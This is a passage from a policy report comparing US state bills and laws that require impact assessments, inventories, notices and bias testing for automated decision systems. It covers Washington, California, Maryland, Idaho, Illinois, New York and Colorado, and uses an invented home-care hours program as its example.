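Once a system was in use, the agency would have had to give the people it affected a notice stating the system's name, vendor and version, the decision it was used for, whether it was a final or support system, the policies that governed it, and how to contest a decision. A separate clause required the agency to be able to explain the basis for a decision in terms a layperson could understand, if necessary by making the vendor write the explanation. A client whose hours fell from 30 to 22 would have learned from the notice that HourSet played a part, but she would probably have had to ask which answers led to the reduction.

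She could also have appealed to a human with the power to reverse the decision. If the decision affected a legal right, the bill called for suspending it immediately, so she might have kept her 30 hours during the appeal. This would have helped people facing cuts much more than new applicants, since suspending a refusal would not give applicants the benefit.

Vendors would have had to make the system and its data "freely available" for testing, auditing or research by the agency or independent third parties. Contracts could not contain nondisclosure terms that impeded this work, and vendors had to waive legal claims that would impede it. These clauses could have been more useful than the report itself, because an outside tester could find a flaw that the agency did not know about. But the bill had no rule on removing names before handing over data, a serious gap because HourSet's data would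 include medical records.

A person injured by a material violation could sue the agency. A court could order the agency to comply or to restore a benefit, but the bill did not provide for damages. For someone who had lost home care, this remedy was more practical than New Jersey's, which required a measurable loss.

### The 2019 hearing and the inventory

Nobody testified against HB 1655 at its hearing on February 6, 2019, according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1655* (2019). Besides Hudgins, the supporters came from the ACLU of Washington, the state branch of the Council on American-Islamic Relations, and the University of Washington's law and engineering schools. They told the committee that vendors used nondisclosure agreements and lawsuits to keep the public from understanding their systems. They cited a Texas school district where no employee could explain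 the scores a system gave to teachers, and where teachers who objected were told to believe the system.

James McMahan of the Washington Association of Sheriffs and Police Chiefs took no position on the bill but questioned what it would cover. He knew of no police agency that treated an algorithm's output as more than an investigative lead. Using the output only as a lead would not have exempted such tools, because a lead supports a human judgment. He also said that some agencies had computerized Static-99R, a scoring tool for assessing the risk posed by sex offenders, and that he could not tell whether the bill covered it. The bill's wording would have exempted a paper version but probably not a computerized one with the same questions and scores.

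On February 22 the committee approved a substitute that removed the accountability report. The Washington State Legislature's *Substitute House Bill 1655* (2019) would instead have required the state's Office of the Chief Information Officer to compile an "algorithmic impact inventory" of every system that state agencies were using, developing or buying, and to deliver it to the legislature by December 1, 2020.

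Each entry would have included most of the old report's contents and some new items. The office would have had to record whether an independent party had tested the system, whether it had a known bias, or whether it was untested for bias. It would also have had to record whether the system affected legal rights and whether it could trigger a weapon. Agencies would no longer have had to give notice, an explanation and an appeal, only to report whether they did, so an agency that gave no notice could have said so and carried on.

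The substitute dropped prior approval, public comment, the bans, the contract rules and the right to sue. It covered only state agencies, which excluded city police departments, and it did not require anyone to publish the inventory. It kept a ban on discrimination by automated systems in the state's civil rights law. The privacy officer also had until January 1, 2021, one month after the inventory was due, to adopt rules addressing any bias the inventory identified. The committee drafted the substitute hastily in places, leaving in a clause that referred to the accountability report it had removed.

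The substitute was better than the original in one respect, since it plainly covered existing systems and set a date for describing them all.

Eight committee members, including the two senior members of the minority party, signed the recommendation to pass the bill. It then went to the House Appropriations Committee, where it died, according to LegiScan's *WA HB1655* (2019). The House report mentions a preliminary fiscal note but gives no cost estimate. It records no appropriation, so the bill set aside no money for the work.

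### SB 5116 and the return of prior approval

Senator Bob Hasegawa reintroduced the report and prior approval requirements in January 2021 with SB 5116. The Washington State Legislature's *Establishing guidelines for government procurement and use of automated decision systems* (2021) put the chief information officer's office in charge of approval and filled several gaps in HB 1655. It required agencies to bring existing systems into compliance by January 1, 2022, or stop using them, and it limited appeals to 20 days. The report had to state whether the system had been tested for bias, and the state had to publish an inventory of systems and audit them every year. The bill also banned agencies from using software that infers traits such as character or political affiliation to make significant decisions about people.

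The new definition covered software that automates, aids or replaces a decision affecting a resident's welfare or rights. It gave calculators and spreadsheets as examples of tools that do not affect decisions in this way. This left it unclear whether the definition covered a spreadsheet that an agency uses to calculate benefits.

EPIC (2021) told senators the bill would be a "landmark step forward". Sampath (2021), writing for Consumer Reports, also supported it but suggested limiting it to machine learning that nobody can explain, or to a short list of traits that no algorithm should assess. The first option would have excluded most hand-written rules, including Michigan's. At the hearing, nobody spoke outright against the bill. Witnesses from the sheriffs' association and the Internet Association, an industry group, signed in as neutral. Witnesses said the bill could accidentally cover,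 among other things, red light cameras, polygraph machines, DNA analysis and the screening of job applicants by years of service, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5116* (2022).

In the committee's answer, the Washington State Legislature's *Substitute Senate Bill 5116* (2021), the test became whether software causes the government to treat one resident differently from another. This excluded antivirus programs but, on any natural reading, still included red light cameras. Until 2024, an agency would only have had to file its report a month before buying a system or putting its own into use. After that, it would have needed approval. County information officers would have reviewed the reports of cities and other local bodies. Three senators voted to pass the substitute and two sent it on without a recommendation.

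The Association of Washington Cities' *Senate looks to create new requirements for automated decision systems* (2022) opposed the bill, partly because checking existing systems would take staff time. By then the bill had been in the Senate's budget committee, Ways & Means, for almost a year.

### The work group and a prison risk score

In the meantime, the legislature had put $12,000 in the state budget for a work group on the subject. Its 28 members, from state agencies, universities and advocacy groups, held ten two-hour meetings in 2021. The legislature told them to test their ideas on a real system, and they chose WA ONE, which predicts whether people in prison or under supervision will reoffend. About 27,000 adults have a WA ONE classification at any time. The classification affects which programs they attend, how often they must report after release, and sometimes where they are imprisoned.

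The group sent the Department of Corrections questions drafted by the ACLU, so this was close to a trial run of an accountability report. According to the Office of the Chief Information Officer's *Automated Decision-Making Systems Workgroup Report* (2021), the vendor considered the algorithm proprietary, and even the department had only limited knowledge of how it worked. The department stated that the design had gone through an "initial analysis of biases", but the vendor had done that analysis and never published it. The only evidence on racial differences was one incomplete chart.

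The evidence on accuracy was better. WA ONE scored 0.72 on a standard measure called the area under the curve. This means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, it would rate the reoffender as higher risk about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The group noted that this score was higher than those of some other tools but still involved "considerable inaccuracy".

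WA ONE shows both the value and the difficulty of approval before use. Under HB 1655, the officer could have refused the tool because the vendor would not let it be tested. The threat of refusal would have been more effective before the state signed a contract than in 2021, when the state already depended on the product. But another law required the department to use a risk assessment system, so a refusal would have forced it to find a replacement or break that law. Faced with that choice, an officer might well have approved a weak report.

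The group made seven recommendations:

- Rank systems by priority, so that the most important get attention first.
- Assess new systems for bias, inaccuracy and openness during procurement.
- Assess existing systems that have legal effects on people, if they process data on a large scale or substantially affect rights.
- Require openness about how agencies buy, develop, test and use systems.
- Adopt a framework for deciding which uses to prohibit.
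- Monitor or audit systems for unequal effects over time.
- Train staff about automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer too much.

None of these gave an outside official the power to refuse a system. Like New York City's task force, the group also failed to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. Some members wanted to include any formula, even one in a spreadsheet, and rely on the ranking to keep trivial cases from taking up staff time. That seems the better approach, because the amount of work spent on a system would depend on its effect on people rather than its technology.

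A revised SB 5116 adopted much of this in January 2022, but replaced the approving official with an 11-member review board that would issue findings. *What are Automated Decision Systems* (Pincus and Ruckle, 2022) records that the bill came off the Ways & Means voting agenda on February 7. It went no further. HB 1655 had also died in a budget committee, which suggests that cost was part of the problem, though the 2022 bill report gives no estimate either.

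### The inventory Washington did make

That year the governor told WaTech, the state's technology agency, to write guidance on buying and using these systems and to make a preliminary inventory of them. WaTech (2023) issued the procurement guidance in December 2023. The inventory came closer to what the 2019 substitute required, but it contained far less information.

WaTech's *Automating Decision-Making System (ADS) Definition Guidance* (2022) told agencies to leave out software that applies criteria set by law, such as a program that checks who can title a vehicle. This exclusion shortened the list but relied on the software applying the law correctly. An agency that had coded a benefits rule incorrectly could reasonably have thought its program was exempt.

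Agencies identified 31 automated decision systems among 6,125 applications in 2022, according to WaTech's *Automated Decision Systems Inventory* (2023). The next year, WaTech asked more plainly whether each application used personal information and whether it made decisions that affect people. Agencies answered yes to both questions for 129 of 8,379 applications. The Health Care Authority's count rose from 0 to 36. Much of the increase probably came from the new questions, so neither year's total is reliable.

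The published lists give only the agency and the name of each application, with short descriptions in separate spreadsheets. Some entries are puzzling, such as a university's email security product. Neither list includes WA ONE, which the state had spent months examining, though the 2023 list includes the Corrections Department's general records system. WaTech recommended a closer review with the people who run the applications. If each of the 129 applications had needed a report under HB 1655, the privacy officer would have had to run 129 comment periods for state agencies alone.

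### SB 5356

Hasegawa's next bill, the Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5356* (2023), applied only to state agencies. Its co-sponsors included J. Wilson, one of the two senators who had declined to recommend SB 5116 in 2021. The report now had 15 parts, and the additions filled the largest gaps in the 2019 version. An agency had to disclose known errors and what it had done about them, the results of people's challenges, and whether the agency or the public could examine the algorithm. For high-risk systems, a qualified outsider had to evaluate accuracy and bias.

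The bill also had a sensible rule for existing systems. If an agency's files held only a vendor's statement that it had checked for bias, the agency had to report that the vendor said so, not that a check had been done. This would have stopped the Corrections Department from presenting WA ONE's unpublished analysis as a completed test. As a concession to vendors, the bill let them require outside testers to leave trade secrets out of their published results.

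The requirement for approval before use had become much weaker. From 2026 an agency would need a finding from the review board before using a new system, but the finding could be that the agency's report failed to show the system met the standards, and no clause clearly barred the agency from using the system anyway. The board would post the finding online and send it to the governor and the legislature, and the agency could revise its report and try again. Publicity might have stopped a controversial system, but probably not one that few people had heard of.

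The bill needed more editing, since it required the state to adopt guidance by January 1, 2023, twelve days before the bill's first reading. The Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill Report SB 5356* (2023) lists the Unemployment Law Project and a group for patients in chronic pain among the supporters at the February 15 hearing, where the police chiefs' association asked again which systems the bill covered. That report, too, mentions a fiscal note but gives no amount.

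The committee did not act before the deadline for policy bills, according to The Nexus of Privacy's *Another try at regulating Automated Decision Systems in Washington state*. SB 5356 lapsed when the 2023–24 legislature ended, and none of the four bills became law. The state's discussion has since widened, and the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Interim Report* (2025) makes recommendations on openness in AI development, health insurers' prior authorization and AI in the workplace.

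Washington did adopt a law, effective July 2021, that requires accountability reports for facial recognition. A state or local agency must write a report on the service, take public comments, and release the final version at least 90 days before using the service, according to the Washington State Legislature. The agency must update the report every two years. SB 5116 would have postponed these requirements to 2026.

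## What did other early state bills and laws require?

Between 2019 and 2021, bills in other states differed in which documents they required and who would read them. Bills in California and Maryland would have required reports from software sellers, while New York's would have required an outsider to assess every government system. The Idaho and Illinois measures, the only ones of these to become law, each covered one kind of tool.

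### California's first bill on software companies

Assemblymember Ed Chau introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2269* (2020) in February of that year. It applied to any "digital or software company" that created or distributed an automated decision system. It was not tied to government purchasing, although the bill that followed it was. For a licensed credit score, the duty therefore fell on the vendor, whereas New Jersey's bill had left unclear who was responsible. A lender that wrote its own scoring model would probably not have been covered, since few people would call a lender a software company.

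The impact assessment had nearly the same contents as the one in the introduced version of New Jersey's bill. Some of the contents were poorly suited to a vendor, because the assessment had to cover how long results are stored and whether consumers can contest them, and both depend mostly on the vendor's customer.

The company also had to determine whether the system had a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, whether it served a legitimate interest, and whether an alternative would do less harm. A court asks much the same questions in a disparate impact case, so each company would have documented both a plaintiff's arguments and its own defense for a possible lawsuit.

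AB 2269's drafters seem to have misread a phrase in New Jersey's bill, which was their model. New Jersey's bill required a description of the system's training, meaning how the software learned from data, but AB 2269 required a description of the "training provided on its use", which sounds like a course for staff. The mistake had a limited effect because the assessment still had to evaluate the training data.

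From March 2022, companies would have sent a yearly summary of each assessment to the Department of Business Oversight, the state's financial regulator. The public would not have seen these summaries. After a significant change to a system, companies would have had 60 days to redo the assessment and resubmit the results, a rule that New Jersey's bill lacked. A company that failed to report would have received a written notice and another 60 days before facing a penalty, but the bill didn't specify the amount. The bill had no size threshold and no high-risk category, so a two-person startup would have had the same duties as a national credit bureau.

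AB 2269 died in the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Public contracts* (2021). Chau was chairing the Assembly committee when it took up his next bill in April 2021, according to the committee's own *Public contracts* (2021).

### AB 13 and the vendor's bid

Chau introduced AB 13 in December 2020 as a revised AB 2269, still aimed at software companies. On March 25, 2021, he replaced the whole text with a bill on state contracts. The new version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill 13* (2021), required a company to write an impact assessment only if it wanted to sell the state a system for a high-risk use, which included any use affecting someone's legal rights, health, job or finances.

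At this stage the assessment was compulsory. An agency could not consider a bid without one, and each assessment had to contain nine things:

- the system's name, vendor, version and general capabilities, including foreseeable ones beyond the planned use
- its purpose, the decisions it supports, and its benefits compared with alternatives, with any research on them
- a thorough explanation of how it works, how inputs lead to outputs, and what nobody should infer from the results
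- the steps the vendor or an outsider had taken to test it for privacy, security, accuracy and bias
- any disparate impacts it might have on groups protected by the state's Unruh Civil Rights Act
- the vendor's internal policies for finding such impacts
- best practices for using the system, limiting the data it collects and storing that data safely
- anything else the agency needed in order to judge or reduce disparate impacts
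- anything else the Department of Technology required by regulation

AB 13's biggest advance on the earlier bills was requiring an explanation of how the system works, which Washington's 2019 bill did not clearly require. Under AB 13, the vendor of HourSet, the invented home care program, would have had to explain how the program turns answers into hours of care. An honest explanation would have shown the state, before it signed the contract, that the program made no allowance for help at night.

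AB 13 did not require vendors to test anything. A company that had never checked for bias could have said so and still submitted a complete bid. But the agency could not choose on price alone. It had to weigh how well each bidder guarded against discrimination, so a company that reported no testing could have lost the contract. This is an easy way to get vendors to test, as long as several companies bid and someone at the agency can tell a good answer from a bad one.

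California's bill would then have required the agency to write its own accountability report within 10 days of awarding the contract. Much of the required content came from Washington's list. California added a requirement to explain how staff would come to understand the system's criteria and "the respective weights of those criteria". The agency would also have had to describe a detailed plan for reducing disparate impacts and say whether people could see and correct their results.

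The bill required the Department of Technology to post both documents within 30 days of the award and keep them online for the length of the contract. Residents would have read about HourSet after the state had bought it, whereas Washington's original bill let them comment beforehand. The bill did not require the publication of trade secrets, and a vendor would be most likely to claim that the explanation of how the system works is a trade secret.

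AB 13's duty applied when the state bought a system, so it did not cover systems the state already owned or wrote itself. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Consumer Reports wanted the bill to cover agency-built software and wanted vendors to tell agencies about significant changes after the sale.

### How the report became voluntary

The Assembly passed AB 13 by 52 votes to 16, but the version of June 24, 2021 only told agencies to "encourage" bidders to include an assessment. If the winning bidder included one, the agency would forward it to the Department of Technology, which could choose whether to publish it. That version also cut most of the agency's accountability report, leaving only a statement on whether people could see their results, get an explanation in plain language, and object.

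Business groups still complained that bidders would feel compelled to file an assessment. Their concern was reasonable, since an agency comparing two similar bids might well prefer the one that included an assessment. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in its analysis that making assessments mandatory would also remove this concern.

The June version did add an inventory. By June 30, 2023, the Department of Technology would have had to list every high-risk system that state agencies were using, developing or buying, including old systems that the March version did not cover. Washington's House committee had similarly replaced detailed duties with a list in 2019. Further amendments in July would have required the inventory again in 2025 and 2027.

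The July amendments also narrowed the definition to software that substantially assists or replaces "discretionary" human decisions. An agency could have argued that a program applying fixed rules replaces no discretion, and that argument might have excluded Michigan's MiDAS. The same committee analysis gives Michigan as its first example of a harmful government system.

CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, reported that opponents had stopped AB 13 in the Senate for 2021, but that it would become a two-year bill, which the Senate could take up again in 2022. The bill never became law, but its proposed inventory returned in 2023 as AB 302, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Department of Technology* (2023) describes as having no known opposition.

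### Maryland's purchasing standards

Maryland's HB 1323, which Delegate Hill introduced in February 2021, also set conditions on state purchases, but in much less detail. Under the Maryland General Assembly's *Algorithmic Decision Systems* (2021), a state unit could buy a system only if it met "responsible artificial intelligence standards". These included full disclosure of the system's capabilities, limitations and potential problems to the buyer, and a "comprehensive and thorough" evaluation of its impact and risks.

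The state could not buy from a vendor that had not made the disclosure. But the bill did not require the disclosure to be in writing, so a sales presentation with a slide on known problems might have been enough. It also did not say whether the vendor, the agency or an outsider should do the evaluation. The Board of Public Works had to write regulations, which could have turned the standards into a form with set questions.

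The fairness standard was much harder to meet, at least as written. It called for action to "eliminate discrimination" and for "equality, tolerance, respect for others, and justice" as goals of the system. No test can show that a benefits calculator has tolerance as a goal. Vendors would have promised it in writing, and officials would have had little basis for accepting one vendor's promise and rejecting another's.

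Like AB 13, the bill did not cover existing systems or those built by agencies. It also would not have given the public any documents to read. A separate clause would have clarified that discrimination through an algorithm counts as discrimination under state law, which could have helped people whether or not anyone documented the system. The House committee scheduled a hearing for March 17, 2021, but the bill went no further.

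### Idaho's open files on pretrial scores

Idaho's HB 118, of 2019, covers only pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate whether a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime if released. Its sponsor, Representative Greg Chaney, had heard news reports of bias in these tools and of companies keeping their methods secret. In MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, he called it "quite frightening" that a model could help set someone's bail without anyone explaining how.

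As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) prohibited the state and local governments from using a tool until formal testing had shown it to be "free of bias". To pass, a tool had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for protected groups and for others, with a balanced rate of error. The government using the tool also had to publish a validation report on its website.

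Those two conditions can conflict. Suppose a tool scores two groups of 1,000 people each, and 200 people in the first group and 400 in the second would miss court. In both groups, it flags 60% of those who would miss court, and half of its flags are correct. It therefore flags 120 people correctly and 120 wrongly in the first group, and 240 of each in the second.

The flags are equally reliable in the two groups, so the tool seems to pass the first condition. But it wrongly flagged 15% of the people in the first group who would have come to court (120 of 800) and 40% of those in the second (240 of 600). If its makers cut the 40% to 15% and the tool still caught the same share of people who would miss court, a flag would be right 73% of the time in the second group but only 50% in the first. On this reading, no realistic tool could pass where the groups miss court at different rates. A looser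 reading of "predict successfully" might have let some tools pass, but an agency would have needed a lawyer and a statistician to determine whether its own tool did.

Opponents in the House committee worried that the test would hinder efforts to use these tools to release more people before trial. Chaney told MuckRock that he would rather lose the tools than use biased ones, but he accepted a bill that let others inspect them for bias.

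The Idaho Legislature's final text requires all documents, data, records and information that the builder used to build or validate the tool to be open to "public inspection, auditing, and testing." The requirement also covers ongoing records and written policies on how the tool is used and validated. The text does not require a bias test or a validation report. It still provides much more than AB 13's explanation, because an outside statistician could rerun the validation and check it.

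A party to a criminal case may also review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score if a court has considered the score or an expert witness has relied on it. A woman whose score rose because of someone else's missed court date could find the mistake and ask the judge to disregard it. Read literally, though, her right begins only once the court has considered the score, which may be after the judge has set bail.

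The law bars a tool's builders and users from claiming trade secret or other intellectual property protection to block discovery (the exchange of evidence before a trial) of the files that the law opens to the public. The introduced version applied this rule only to criminal cases. The final version also covers civil cases, so someone suing over a tool can rely on the rule. The clause does not mention requests made outside a lawsuit, such as a journalist's, but the public's right to inspect the files has no trade secret exception either.

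The law is weaker on access to the files. It names no office that must hold them, sets no deadline for producing them and has no penalty. It also doesn't require anyone to remove names from the data, which may well include criminal records. If a builder ignored a researcher's requests, the researcher would probably have to sue.

The House passed the bill 66–2 and the Senate 33–0, and the governor signed it on March 28, 2019, according to the Idaho Legislature's official history. It took effect that July. The wording remains in the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho Code § 19-1910* (2026). Some accounts are wrong, including *state laws on rats* ("rats" are risk assessment tools), which lists the abandoned bias test as law.

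A court order brought back testing years later. In November 2024, the Idaho Supreme Court's *In re Approval of Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2024) ordered that, from 2025, Idaho courts may consider only tools the Supreme Court has approved. It approved two, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, and required that each be validated locally within five years and every five years after that. Validation checks whether the scores predict the outcomes they are meant to predict. The order does not mention comparing results between racial or other groups.

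### Illinois and the recorded job interview

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, passed in 2019 and in force since January 1, 2020, requires disclosure to job applicants. It covers employers who ask applicants to record video interviews and then use software to analyze them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, the employer must tell applicants before the interview that it may use such software, explain how the software works and what general types of characteristics it considers, and get their consent.

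Because the notice comes before the interview, the applicant can still decline, but the Act does not require the employer to offer another kind of interview. The Act also requires little detail in the explanation. An employer could write that the software considers "word choice, tone of voice and facial expression". An applicant who had suffered a stroke would learn from this that her face might count against her, but not how much it counted or whether anyone had tested the software on people like her.

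According to the Illinois General Assembly's *2023 Illinois Compiled Statutes* (2023), the law also bars an employer from sharing the recording except with people whose expertise or technology is needed to evaluate the applicant. If the applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same, including any backups. Deletion protects the applicant's privacy, but it may also destroy evidence the applicant would need to challenge the decision.

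The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 102-0047* (2021) added a yearly report on race to the 2019 Act, which had not required employers to check for bias or report anything to the state. Employers that rely "solely" on the software to decide who gets an in-person interview must record the race and ethnicity of the applicants who get one, those who don't, and those who are hired. The Illinois General Assembly's *Report of demographic data* requires them to send the figures to the Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity by December 31. The department then tells the governor and the legislature whether the data shows racial bias.

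Suppose an employer's software invites 300 of 600 white applicants and 60 of 200 Black applicants. The department would see rates of 50% and 30%. That gap would be a good reason to look closer, but the department would have no information on qualifications, which might help explain it. The required figures also leave out sex, age, disability and the name of the software. If five employers using the same product all reported a gap, the department could not tell from the figures that they had the product in common.

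The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity's *2024 Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act Report* (2025) states that no employer submitted any data for the year ending November 30, 2024. The one-page report does not show whether no employer in Illinois relied on the software alone, or whether some did and ignored the law, which sets no penalty. The most likely reason for the lack of data is that the law covers only employers that rely "solely" on the software, so an employer can avoid the duty by having a recruiter glance at the software's choices before the invitations go out.

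### New York's outside assessors

The New York State Assembly's *digital fairness act* (2021), which Assemblymember Cruz introduced in March of that year as A6042, was the most ambitious of the early bills. Much of it concerned privacy in business. The part on automated decisions covered the state, its agencies, local governments and public benefit corporations. None of them could acquire or use an automated decision system until a "neutral third party" had written an impact assessment and the government had published it.

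The assessor would have studied the system's "statistical impacts" on groups protected by the state's human rights law, as well as privacy and security. The assessment would also have included a detailed description of the system and its design, training, data and purpose. Measuring group differences and using an assessor who did not work for the business whose product was under review would have solved two problems in New Jersey's bill. A state council would have set minimum standards for assessors and kept a public list of those who met them. A government could still have gone ahead with a system that got a bad assessment, as long as it published the assessment and answered the public's comments.

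The bill also required governments to repeat the assessment every two years, with the first assessment of existing systems due within a year. It defined an automated decision system as any software, system or process "designed to aid or replace human decision making", with no exception for minor tools. A village that used a spreadsheet to decide which roads to repair first would have needed an outside assessor every two years. Qualified assessors would soon have been scarce even if only a small share of New York's software had met this definition.

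A second document, the use policy, had 12 parts and had to appear online at least 90 days before the government acquired a system. Many parts resemble Washington's list, including the mention of free products from vendors. But the policy also had to include "relevant technical information", which the bill defined to include source code, training data, and records of bias and validation tests. This went further than James Vacca's original New York City bill, which covered source code but not training data.

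The public would have had 45 days to comment on each document. If the system helped determine people's rights, benefits, opportunities or services, a city or county council or the state legislature would then have had to hold a hearing and approve it. Approval had to come before the government asked vendors for proposals, but the use policy, which came even earlier, had to name the vendor, the version and the purchase cost. An agency that wanted HourSet would therefore have had to know which vendor it would choose before asking for proposals.

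The notice to individuals was the best in this group. It had to explain how the system made the decision, which variables it considered, how much a human was involved and whether the final decision differed from the system's recommendation. A home care client could have learned that HourSet recommended 22 hours and that her caseworker had simply accepted it, and then asked for a human review. The bill also made governments keep a copy of the old system when they changed it, so that people could still challenge decisions it had made. None of the other bills dealt with challenges to decisions made by replaced systems.

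A6042 never left the Assembly's consumer affairs committee, but a later bill also proposed outside review. The New York State Senate describes a 2025 bill that would require government systems to undergo and pass a civil rights audit by a neutral third party.

### Study commissions

Several states considered studying AI or automated decisions before requiring any documentation. Vermont created an artificial intelligence task force by law in 2018. Its final report, in January 2020, recommended a permanent commission and a code of ethics but no new regulation of AI for the time being. A 2019 Massachusetts bill would have set up a commission on automated decisions by state government, but it did not pass.

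New York legislators proposed a state task force in 2019, and A6042 later used almost the same definition as the New York State Legislature's *automated decision systems task force*. In California, AB 2269 included an advisory task force of eight people from advocacy groups, government, software companies and universities. Another of Chau's bills, AB 976, would have created a commission on how AI could improve state services, not on whether existing systems treat people fairly. The bill stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee.

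A commission costs less than a reporting system, but a commission with no right to demand documents is likely to get too little information, as New York City's task force and Washington's work group did.

### The early bills and laws compared

| Bill or law | Who must comply | What they write | Who reads it | Must anyone test for bias? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey A5430 (2019) | Large businesses and data brokers | Impact assessment; record of any bias found | State consumer affairs director | They must study bias, but no set test or figures | Passed one committee; died January 2020 |
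| Washington HB 1655 (2019), as introduced | Public agencies | Accountability report; notice to people affected | Privacy officer, public, people affected | No, but the report covers possible effects on civil rights | Committee replaced the report with an inventory; died |
| Idaho HB 118 (2019) | Builders and users of pretrial risk tools | No new report; existing files open to inspection | Public; defendants see their own scores | No; amendments removed the test | Law since July 2019 |
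| Illinois video interview law (2019) | Employers using software to analyze recorded interviews | Notice and explanation before the interview | Job applicants | No | Law since January 2020 |
| Illinois amendment (2021) | Employers relying solely on that software to pick people for in-person interviews | Yearly figures by race and ethnicity | State commerce department, which reports to the governor and legislature | The department checks the figures | Law; no data for the year to November 2024 |
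| California AB 2269 (2020) | Software companies | Impact assessment; yearly summary | Financial regulator gets the summary | Yes, continually | Died in committee |
| California AB 13 (March 2021) | Vendors bidding for high-risk state contracts; agencies that buy | Compulsory impact assessment; agency accountability report | Agency, then the public, without trade secrets | No, but vendors describe any tests | Replaced by the June version |
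| California AB 13 (June 2021) | Same vendors and agencies; Department of Technology | Voluntary assessment; short agency statement; inventory | Agency and department; legislature gets the inventory | No | Stopped in the Senate; never became law |
| Maryland HB 1323 (2021) | State units buying systems, and so their vendors | Disclosure of limits and problems; risk evaluation; no set form | Buying agency | No set test, though systems must meet a fairness standard | No progress after the committee stage |
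| New York A6042 (2021) | State and local government | Outside impact assessment; use policy; notices | Public, lawmakers, people affected | Yes, by an outsider, with no pass mark | Died in committee |
| Vermont task force (2018) | The task force | Study and recommendations | Legislature and public | No | Reported January 2020 |
| Massachusetts commission bill (2019) | The proposed commission | Study of government systems | Legislature and public | No | Did not pass |

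## Which documentation duties have states put into law since?

Colorado passed the broadest of these laws, then replaced it with a narrower one before any company had to comply. The original, SB 24-205 of May 2024, was the first comprehensive state AI law, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). It would have required companies to write yearly impact assessments. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and requires no impact assessment.

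### What Colorado's 2024 law required

SB 24-205 covered high-risk systems, which it defined as AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination by the system. A company that met the law's requirements gained a legal presumption that it had used such care, so its documentation would have been useful in court.

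A developer had to give each deployer:

- the system's foreseeable uses, and any uses known to be harmful or inappropriate
- its purpose, intended benefits and outputs
- a summary of the kinds of training data, and how the developer had checked the data for bias
- how the developer had tested the system for performance and discrimination before selling it, and what it had done about the risks
- known or foreseeable limitations
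- how to use the system, how not to use it, and how a person should monitor it

The developer also had to post a public summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had caused or probably caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general and its customers within 90 days.

The deployer had to run a risk-management program and write an impact assessment every year, plus another within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The assessment had seven parts:

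- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce it
- the categories of data going in, and the outputs
- the categories of any data the deployer had used to customize the system
- the metrics used to evaluate performance, and the known limitations
- what the deployer did to tell people about the system
- monitoring and safeguards after launch, including human oversight

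The fifth part of the assessment improved on New Jersey's bill, which required a study of accuracy but no figures. But a deployer that had used no metrics had none to report. Deployers had to keep the assessment and show it to the attorney general on request. Those with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from writing one if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

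A person who received an adverse decision was entitled to be told the main reasons for it, how much the system had contributed to it, and the types and sources of data the system had used. The person could also correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human.

### The five items in the 2026 law

Colorado senators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, 2026. Both chambers had passed it by May 9 (34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House), and the governor signed it on May 14, according to the bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It dropped the earlier AI act's requirements for risk-management programs, impact assessments and reasonable care, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026).

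The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, as any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. A program of hand-written rules fits that definition. Calculators do not count, and neither do spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. The law applies when the output "materially influences" a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the result.

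Colorado's law probably wouldn't cover a system like Michigan's anyway. It excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, and a deployer must be "a person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state unemployment agency.

From January 2027, a developer must make five things available to each deployer, in a form the deployer can reasonably understand:

1. A general statement of the intended uses and the known harmful or inappropriate uses.
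2. The categories of data used to train the system, as far as the developer knows them.
3. The known limitations, including known risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system.
4. Instructions for using the system, monitoring it and having a human review its results.
5. Whatever else the deployer reasonably needs to write its own notices to the people affected. If the developer withholds something, it must say so.

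The 2024 law required developers to disclose limitations that were known or reasonably foreseeable, while the 2026 law requires them to disclose only known ones. A developer that never tested its product on older applicants therefore has no known problem with them to report, and its short document can still be truthful. The 2024 law also required developers to describe how they had evaluated the system, which would have revealed the missing test. Under the 2026 law, the deployer would have to notice the gap and ask about it.

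The rule on updates is better. A developer must tell deployers about any change, including to model parameters or default settings, that is likely to affect the system's results in a way that matters for its intended use. This would often cover retraining a model on newer data, for which New Jersey's bill had no rule. The law sets no deadline beyond "a reasonable time". A developer may use public release notes if it tells each deployer directly that they are out.

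Developers and deployers must both keep records for at least three years, long enough to show that they complied. A developer's records must include version identifiers and logs of changes. These may be valuable because an investigator looking into a refusal from two years ago first has to know which version of the software produced it. Developers and deployers don't routinely send any of these records to the state.

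### What a refused person learns

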